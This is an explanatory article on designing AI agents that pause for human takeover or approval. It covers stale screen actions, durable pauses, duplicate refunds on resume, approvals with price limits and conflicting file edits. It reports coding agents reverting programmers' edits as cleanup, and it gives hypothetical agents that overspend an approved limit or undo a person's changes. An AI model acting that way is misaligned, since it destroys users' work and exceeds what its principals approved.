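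Letting the agent resume after a few minutes of inactivity would be worse, because the person may have entered a new address but not yet saved it, or may be on the phone to the bank. It would be better to send a reminder after two minutes without activity and, after ten, to end the takeover but keep the agent paused. Operator already made a similar check when the agent was in control. On sensitive sites such as email, it paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. The same check could detect an abandoned takeover.

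The browser session may end before the person finishes. Browser Use's *Human in the loop* warns that its sessions end after 15 minutes of inactivity and after four hours at most. It recommends sending the agent a small task such as "wait" if the person needs longer, which suggests that the person's own clicks may not reset the inactivity timer. Waits that outlast the session need a saved record of the task.

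Some people who take over never hand back control, because they finish the whole job themselves. Huq and colleagues measure the handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more action. One group of users had a low rate because they stepped in late and tended to complete the task. That isn't a failure, but the agent has to notice that the task is done. If the insurance customer logs in and also pays for the renewal, the agent should look for the confirmation before it tries to pay.

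The person also needs to know that the agent has resumed. OpenAI warned early users of its cloud browser that a task could appear paused on an iPhone after they approved an action. It also warned that the final screenshot could be blank even though the task was complete, and told users to check the result before trying again. Someone who retried without checking might book the same table twice.

### Looking again after handback

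Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer toner for no more than £90. The agent reaches the checkout and takes a screenshot, which shows delivery to 12 Mill Lane, a total of £84 and a "Place order" button. The shop then asks for a login. The manager takes over, signs in, remembers that the office has moved, changes the address to 40 Dock Street and hands back control.

The new address raises the total to £97 and adds a line to the page, which pushes the button down. If the agent continues from its old screenshot, it may click where the button used to be and select "Use previous address" instead. An agent that finds the button by its label would click the right one, but it would spend £97 while working from the old total of £84.

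Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on ten open-source agents, including Bytebot. In nine purpose-built cases and on five real websites, something changed after the agent looked at the page but before it acted. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that worked only from screenshots were vulnerable to every type. Agents that identified buttons by their place in the page's code often handled a changed layout, but not a changed price or an expired code. In these tests the page changed by itself while the agent was thinking, usually for seconds. A person who takes over the screen does so to change something, and the takeover can last for minutes.

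*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch (2026)* gives a definition of such a stale action. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s*, and 0 if it isn't. If the agent chose the action from screen *o* but carries it out on screen *s*, the action is stale when

*v*(*a*, *o*) > *v*(*a*, *s*)

For the toner order, a "valid" click has to keep within the manager's £90 limit as well as work on the page. Clicking "Place order" was valid at £84 but is invalid at £97.

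Jiang and colleagues propose recording every relevant change to the page after the agent looks at it. Just before acting, the software checks the record and, if it finds a change, cancels the action and alerts the user. This cuts the time in which an unnoticed change can do harm from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. After a takeover, though, the check would nearly always find a change, because logging in alters the page, and the person who just logged in hardly needs an alert. The software should instead discard whatever the agent had planned and take a new screenshot.

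When a person hands control back to the agent, the system should invalidate all of the agent's earlier observations. Numbering observations does not catch a change made after the latest one. In an experiment in *Nexus (2026)*, an outside controller changed a selection on a web page after an agent had looked at it. The system rejected actions based on an observation that a newer one had replaced, but if nobody had taken a new snapshot since the change, it treated the old observation as current and let the action through. The same problem arises when a person takes over and no screenshots are taken.

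The agent may also take a screenshot while the page is still loading after the login, see an empty basket, and start adding toner again. It should wait until the page has loaded and check that it is looking at the right tab, since some logins open a new one. Someone with a personal and a work account could easily sign in to the wrong one. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to review which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue.

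An agent that still has the old address in its notes may see Dock Street in a correct new screenshot, take it for its own mistake, and change it back. *OpenGCUA* makes the related point that an agent on a shared computer shouldn't attribute every change to itself. After a takeover, the agent should assume that the person made the changes on purpose. If a change conflicts with the original instructions, as the £97 total does, the agent should ask about it.

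### Passwords and what the agent can see

An agent that watches the whole takeover would know that the manager changed the address. It might also record the manager's password.

During a takeover, Bytebot records every click and keystroke, takes screenshots, and warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured. For logins, it offers a separate Desktop tab that records nothing, where users can sign in before starting a task. But if a login expires during the task, the agent asks for help, which starts a recorded takeover. If the user switches to the Desktop tab without releasing control, the task gets stuck. If they release control first, the agent resumes at a login page it can't get past.

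ChatGPT agent didn't take screenshots while the user had control. Afterwards it tried to resume the task where it had left off, but OpenAI warned that the agent might have to restart the run or prompt the user again. Such an agent can see a new address if the page it returns to shows one, but not a setting that the person changed two pages earlier. Its first new screenshot can also capture private information, such as account recovery codes, so the person should leave any page that shows it before handing back control.

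The sign-in form in ChatGPT Work avoids much of this by giving the user a form to fill in instead of control of the whole browser. The user enters a username and password, and a security code if the site needs one. The username and password go directly to the remote browser without the model seeing them. Someone who uses only the form can't change the delivery address, so the agent has less to reconstruct. OpenAI doesn't promise that the model won't see passwords during a full takeover, which users may still need when the agent gets stuck elsewhere.

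The form protects the password but leaves the browser signed in for later tasks. Notebookcheck points out that the stored login is enough to enter the account without the password or second factor. This saves the user from repeated login requests, but it also means the agent can still get into the account a week later. Users who don't want that have to clear the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

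The person also has to be sure the login page is real. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-7021* describes a flaw in Operator that let a malicious site fill the screen with fake browser controls and capture what the user typed. In ChatGPT Work, a separate model now checks for phishing before the form appears, and the user can inspect the website's address.

Other recordings can capture a password even if the model never sees it. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* (2026) describes the product's optional recording feature, which stores mouse and keyboard events. Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes saving a person's actions and screenshots as training data for agents. A developer who turns on either feature should check what it records during a login.

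A compromise would be to record nothing during the takeover and give the agent a short list of changes at the end. For the toner order, the list might read "signed in; delivery address changed to 40 Dock Street". The browser could draft the list by comparing the page before and after, and the person could correct it before pressing "Done". The browser can leave out password fields automatically, but people often type security codes and card numbers into ordinary text boxes, so the list should name the fields that changed and include a new value only if the person agrees.

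## Software agents that pause for an answer and resume later

A program that asks a question at 5 p.m. on Friday may not get an answer until 9 a.m. on Monday. Its browser session will have ended long before then, and the program itself may have stopped running.

An agent that waits by leaving its program running at the line where it asked can easily lose its task, as ZenML, which makes software for running agents, explains in its documentation. The half-finished task exists only in that running process, so it disappears if someone restarts the computer or installs a new version of the software. Suppose a company restarts each server once a week at a random time. A wait from Friday to Monday takes up 64 of the week's 168 hours, so it has a 38% chance of including a restart. ZenML also points out that the helper can answer only at the keyboard attached to that process.

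### A pause that survives a restart

Several companies make software that lets a task outlive the process that started it. A pause of this kind, called durable, works roughly like this:

1. The agent saves a checkpoint containing the results of its finished work and the place where it will continue.
2. It stores the question with an ID and a deadline, then notifies the helper.
3. The process stops, which frees its memory and processor for other work.
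4. The helper answers, and the system stores the answer with the open question that has the same ID.
5. A new process, perhaps on another computer, loads the checkpoint.
6. The agent reads the answer and continues. If the deadline passes first, it continues without one.

The agent has to store the question before notifying anyone, in case the helper replies at once.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* (2026) gives an example of an agent that asks for approval when a language model proposes a risky action, such as deleting test data from a company's live database. The agent can wait for days without using any computing power, and the time limit for an answer keeps running even if the server restarts. The agent ignores any decision that doesn't carry the ID of its open request.

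DBOS's *Reliable Human-in-the-Loop* describes storing both the deadline and the answer in a database. DBOS guarantees that the agent will receive any answer the database has accepted, even if the agent's server was down when the helper replied. The agent also publishes its status, so a company can give its helpers one inbox listing every waiting agent. This is useful because a paused agent that uses no resources is easy to forget.

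The short example from DBOS addresses the answer to an agent, not to a particular question. That is enough if the agent asks only once. But if it asks two questions and the helper double-clicks "approve" on the first, the extra approval might count as the answer to the second. A developer can prevent this by including the question's ID in the answer, as Temporal does.

Genkit, an open-source framework from Google, can resume a paused agent in two ways, which Genkit's *Agent interrupts* calls "respond" and "restart". With "respond", the helper's answer becomes the result of the paused action, and the action doesn't run again. With "restart", the action runs again, for example after someone renews an expired login. Genkit checks that a restarted action matches the original request and has exactly the same input. Without this check, someone could get approval for a harmless command and then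 substitute a destructive one.

### Refunding a customer twice

An agent that resumes from a saved checkpoint may repeat some of the code it ran before it paused. LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. A function called interrupt pauses the agent in the middle of a step, and LangGraph saves the agent's state. According to the current documentation, when the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns the whole step from the beginning, including any code before the pause. On this second run, the interrupt call returns the helper's answer instead of pausing.

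Suppose an agent handles a complaint in one step. It refunds the customer $80, writes a letter of apology, pauses for a manager to approve the letter, and then sends it. When the manager approves the letter, the step restarts from the beginning, and the agent refunds the customer another $80.

The problem gets worse if the manager asks for changes. If the developer wrote the step as a loop that pauses again after each correction, and the manager asks for two corrections before approving, the step will run four times and the refunds could total $320.

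The language model also writes the letter again when the step restarts, and the wording may be different. The customer then gets a different letter from the one the manager approved, perhaps with a promise that the manager never saw.

Like LangGraph, the Strands Agents framework runs code again when the answer arrives, in its case the interrupted tool. According to CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint Manual*, Eino also reran the interrupted step before version 0.7.0, and the step lost its original input unless the developer had saved it.

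This surprises developers. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony reports that his team's steps included work before each pause that should have happened exactly once. He asked whether a step could detect that it was resuming, and another user replied that no supported way exists. LangGraph has an internal marker for resuming, but the marker also turns on when a step retries after an error, so it doesn't reliably show that a person has answered.

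### Two ways to prevent the second refund

One remedy is to move the refund to after the pause, so that the agent pays once the manager has approved the letter. But the customer then waits all weekend for money that nobody needed to approve. It is better to put the refund and the drafting in separate steps before the one that pauses, so that LangGraph saves the result of each first. The agent then sends the same letter that the manager approved.

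Neither arrangement is completely safe. LangChain warns that a step can fail after it has acted but before it has finished. If the server crashes just after the payment goes through, LangGraph has no record of the payment, and retrying the step will repeat it.

The other remedy covers this case. The agent gives the refund a unique key, such as "complaint 1041, refund 1", and sends it with the payment request. The payment service records each key. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the result of the first payment and moves no money, which makes the refund idempotent.

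| | Refund before the pause | Refund after the pause | Refund before the pause, with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Pays $80 | Pays nothing | Pays $80 |
| Run after approval | Pays $80 | Pays $80 | Service recognises the key and pays nothing |
| Total | $160 | $80 | $80 |
| If a crash follows a payment and the step runs again | Pays another $80 | Pays another $80 | Pays nothing more |

The agent must derive the key from the complaint. If it picked a random key each time the step ran, the second run would have a new key and the service would pay again. The amount alone can't serve as the key, since a customer may be owed two separate refunds of $80. The service also has to store the key for longer than the pause can last. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, it could pay twice when the agent resumes after a weekend.

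When a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check the order for an existing refund before issuing one, although two processes that check at the same moment could both find nothing and both issue refunds. The reply to Anthony suggests another option, storing a marker that the work is done. The agent has to save that marker outside the step, because a paused step hasn't yet saved anything it was going to save at the end.

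### Other ways a resumed step can go wrong

LangGraph matches answers to questions within a step by their order. Suppose a step asks a manager whether to give a customer a discount, but skips this question if the customer isn't a member. It then asks whether to send a letter. The manager says yes to the discount, but the customer's membership lapses before the step restarts, so the step skips the discount question. LangGraph then applies the saved "yes" to the letter question, and the agent sends a letter that nobody has approved. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the questions in the same order and never to skip one.

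Error-handling code can also disable the pause. LangGraph pauses a step by raising an exception, the signal a program uses to report an error. Developers often catch every exception so that a small fault doesn't stop the program. Doing so also catches the pause exception before it reaches LangGraph, so the agent may continue without approval.

The developer must also supply the same thread ID when resuming, because LangGraph uses it to find the saved state. A new ID starts an empty run, in which the agent might start the complaint over and refund the customer again, though a key based on the complaint number would still prevent the second refund.

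### Approving one price and paying another

Suppose an agent asks its manager on Monday whether to buy 40 office chairs, which cost $150 each, or $6,000 in all. The manager approves on Wednesday, but the price has since risen to $180 each, or $7,200 in all. The answer has the right ID and the agent has not yet acted, so if the question was just "Buy the 40 chairs?", nothing in the pause itself would stop the agent from spending the extra $1,200.

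LangChain advises developers to read the price, the stock and any relevant policy again after a long pause, before the agent changes anything. That tells the agent that the price has changed, but not whether the manager would still agree. The approval therefore needs to record what the manager agreed to:

- the action, here 40 chairs of a particular model from a particular supplier
- the most the agent may pay
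- when the approval expires
- whether the agent has already used it.

The manager might approve spending up to $6,300 until 5 p.m. on Friday. When the agent resumes, it checks the time and the current price. At $155 a chair, the total is $6,200 and the agent can buy. At $180 a chair, it has to send a new question with the new total, $7,200.

Some tolerance for price changes is useful. If the price changed by a dollar or two every day and each answer took two days, an approval for exactly $6,000 would nearly always be out of date when it arrived, and the agent might never buy the chairs. But the manager should set the tolerance, because an agent that decides what counts as a small difference is partly approving its own purchase.

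An expiry date helps with changes that the agent doesn't know to look for, such as a plan to close the office. The agent should still check the price and whether a colleague has bought the chairs in the meantime.

The price can still change in the short time between the agent reading it and placing the order. The limit is therefore safest in the order itself, if the shop accepts one, because the shop can then refuse to sell at more than $6,300. Genkit's check that the input is unchanged helps only if the input contains the limit, since "Buy 40 chairs" is the same input at any price.

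ZenML's Kitaru software reuses a helper's first answer when a developer replays a saved run, provided that the agent asks the same question at the same point. It identifies the question by its position and a short code calculated from its wording. This spares the helper from repeating answers while a developer is testing. With a real purchase, however, "Buy the 40 chairs?" would match the old approval even if the price had changed. If the question included the price, as in "Buy the 40 chairs for $7,200?", a new price would produce a different code and a new request. Including the important facts in the question therefore informs the manager and prevents Kitaru from reusing an approval after those facts change.

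The manager may also change the order instead of approving it. When another system handles approvals, LangChain recommends treating a changed request as a new job rather than using the answer to rewrite the original. If the manager cuts the order to 30 chairs, the agent should prepare a new order and check its details, because a bulk discount may no longer apply. *The Warm Handoff Pattern*, a tianpan.co blog post, says more generally that an agent can simply continue only after a plain approval, and that after a change or new information it needs to work out which earlier steps are still valid.

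### What silence should mean

Existing software differs in what it does when nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Temporal's example ends the request after five minutes unless the developer changes the limit, and DBOS's example treats a missed deadline as a refusal.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, also leaves its multiple-choice questions open by default. A user can set a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, after which the agent uses its own judgement and may ask again later. The software shows a countdown for the last 20 seconds, and pressing any key restarts the timer. When time runs out, it submits any options the user has already selected, even if they hadn't finished answering. The limit doesn't apply to requests for permission, so commands that need the user's approval still wait for it.

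The right default depends on what happens if the agent acts wrongly and what happens if it does nothing.

| What silence should mean | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | A mistake is costly and delay does little harm | Deleting customer records |
| Do the reversible part | Some of the work commits nobody to anything | Comparing suppliers and preparing the chair order without placing it |
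| Ask someone else | Both acting without authority and doing nothing are harmful | Renewing an insurance policy that lapses at midnight |

Cancelling the task is a safer default for most software than for a car, which may block the road if it does nothing. But the agent should tell the person who set the task that it has cancelled it, or they may assume the work is done.

Asking a second helper works only if the agent leaves enough time. If a policy lapses at midnight, the renewal takes half an hour and the second helper usually needs four hours to reply, the agent must ask that person by 7.30 p.m. If it asked the first helper at noon, that helper has seven and a half hours to reply. If the agent instead waited for the first helper until midnight, the policy would lapse whenever that helper was away.

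The agent can often do the reversible part of a task while it waits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop before irreversible or destructive actions. With a suitable tool, the model can also ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. This addresses what tianpan.co calls "dependency freeze", in which one open question halts unrelated parts of a task.

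Reversible work can still waste time. If the agent assumes the customer wants euros and spends three hours writing a report, but the customer wants dollars, most of those three hours may be wasted. So the agent should put off the parts that depend most on its guess.

An answer can arrive just as the deadline passes. If one process records the approval while another cancels the task, the helper may believe the task went ahead when it didn't. The stored question's status should therefore change only once, from "open" to either "approved" or "expired", and the helper should see the final status.

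### A timer that kept the agents idle

Deadlines can also fail because something keeps extending them. GenBrain AI's *The Human Gate That Kept Every Agent Idle for Hours* describes one such case at a company that uses agents in roles such as marketing and security. This is a single company's report about its own software, and GenBrain AI sells a platform for such agents.

The agents stopped after each task, so a separate program prompted them to look for more work. To avoid interrupting a conversation, this program stayed silent for 15 minutes after anyone used an agent's terminal, the window for typing commands to it. Because the agents were idle, the founder kept checking on them, about every ten minutes and usually for some 30 seconds. Each check restarted the 15-minute wait, so the program never prompted the agents and they stayed idle.

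Two other bugs also contributed to the stoppage. Urgent messages should have woken an agent immediately, but they were subject to the same timer. Some messages between agents never arrived because a script used the wrong name for a password setting.

GenBrain AI cut the timer to 120 seconds, let urgent messages through and corrected the setting. With one check every ten minutes, the timer now blocks the agents for only two or three of those minutes. The company concludes that the timer must be shorter than the interval between checks, but this works only while few people are checking. If five people each checked every ten minutes at evenly spaced times, someone would check every two minutes, and the 120-second timer would hardly ever run out.

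The underlying mistake was to treat reading as a sign that a person had taken control. It would be better to start the timer when the person types, rather than when they open the window. Someone who wants the agent to stay paused longer could press a "hold" button, which urgent messages should not override. GenBrain AI accepts that an urgent message may now interrupt a person, who can redirect the agent. Such an interruption is a minor problem when the person is chatting with the agent, but a serious one when they have stopped it from sending the wrong invoice to 500 customers.

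### Editing the same files

People often keep working while a coding agent does. Both may edit the same file without either having asked the other for anything.

Suppose an agent reads a file that calculates prices. While it plans a change, the programmer corrects the tax rate in the same file and saves it. If the agent then writes back its version of the whole file, it restores the old tax rate. This is the same race as Ana and Ben's over their hotel booking.

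The code editor Zed has used a strict check against stale edits. Its code in *Fix stale edits (#42895)* compares the time the file last changed with the time recorded when the agent last read it. If they differ, Zed rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. After a successful edit, Zed updates the recorded time so that the agent's own changes don't block its next edit.

Claude Code now has a looser rule for files that have changed since the agent read them. Its Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another, and the old text must appear exactly once in the file unless the agent chooses to replace every copy. An edit to a changed file can still go through if the old text matches the current file exactly and unambiguously. The agent also gets a notice that the file contains other changes. If the text no longer matches, the agent has to read the file again.

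In the tax example, the agent's edit to a different line would succeed and the new tax rate would survive. A strict check would have made the agent reread the whole file for no benefit. But matching text can't detect every conflict. If the programmer renames "tax" to "vat_rate" at the top of the file, and the agent adds a line at the bottom that uses "tax", the text still matches, so the edit succeeds but the program breaks. The agent therefore needs to act on the notice and run the program's tests.

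A small edit is safer than replacing a whole file whenever someone else may be working on the file, because a replacement has no old text to match. Anthropic lets newer models overwrite some existing files they haven't read in the current session, as long as reading them wouldn't have needed the user's permission.

The timing of the check matters too. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outsider's reading of an earlier version of the code, describes two checks. The software checked the file before asking the user to approve an edit, so that nobody reviewed a change that was bound to fail. It checked again immediately before writing, because the file could have changed during the review. Only the second check protects the programmer's work, even when the user approves quickly.

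### What coding agents do about unexpected changes

An agent that detects a change may still respond to it wrongly. It may undo the programmer's edit or the new delivery address in the toner order. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reverted files he had changed while it was working, as a form of "clean up". Another user, in *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, described an agent in the Cursor editor that tried to revert manual edits it considered unintended. These are two complaints about older models, but the fault would be serious because it can destroy work that exists nowhere else.

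The instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbid the agent from reverting changes it didn't make unless the user explicitly asks. It should ignore changes in unrelated files and work with changes in files it has recently edited. But if it notices unexpected changes during its work, it must stop immediately and ask the user what to do.

That last rule could make working together tedious. If a programmer saved a change every two minutes and the agent noticed each one, it would stop 30 times an hour. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule since. An anonymous Diffchecker post, *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, compares two Codex prompts. Under the older one, the agent stops only if a change directly conflicts with its task. Under the newer one, it assumes that the user or an automatic tool made the change, works with it, and asks only if the task has become impossible. Anyone can post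 text on Diffchecker, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI uses.

"Impossible" is probably too strict a condition. If the programmer has already fixed the bug in a different way, the agent can still finish its own fix, but the program will then contain two fixes. The older wording would cover this case, because the programmer's fix conflicts directly with the task. Under all three versions, the agent should leave the other person's changes alone, which is the most important point.

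### Why not lock the file?

A lock would prevent these conflicts by keeping the programmer out of a file until the agent had finished with it. Exclusive control makes sense for a robot arm because a wrong movement may be impossible to undo. An agent working with files can usually check for a change, reread the file and retry within seconds.

Suppose an agent works on ten files for an hour, and the programmer changes two of them meanwhile. If reading a file again and adjusting the edit takes 20 seconds, checking for changes before writing adds 40 seconds to the agent's work. Locking all ten files could keep the programmer waiting for most of the hour. The agent also can't know at the start which files it will need, so it would either lock too many or have to add locks as it went. If it then paused over the weekend for an answer, the files would stay locked until Monday.

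Checking a file for changes before editing works less well when the agent and the programmer are constantly changing the same lines. The agent may read the file, plan an edit and find each time that the text has changed. It should then stop and agree with the programmer on who will edit that part. OpenAI's *Prompting* tells users not to let two Codex sessions modify the same files. For longer jobs, Claude Code can work in a separate copy of the project called a worktree, and the programmer combines the two versions afterwards. This avoids interruptions during the work, but the conflicts come up all at once at the end.

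The check compares files on the disk, so it also can't detect changes that the programmer has typed but not yet saved. The agent may edit the file, and the programmer may then save an older version over it. Like the agent, the programmer's editor therefore needs to warn before saving if the file has changed since the programmer opened it.
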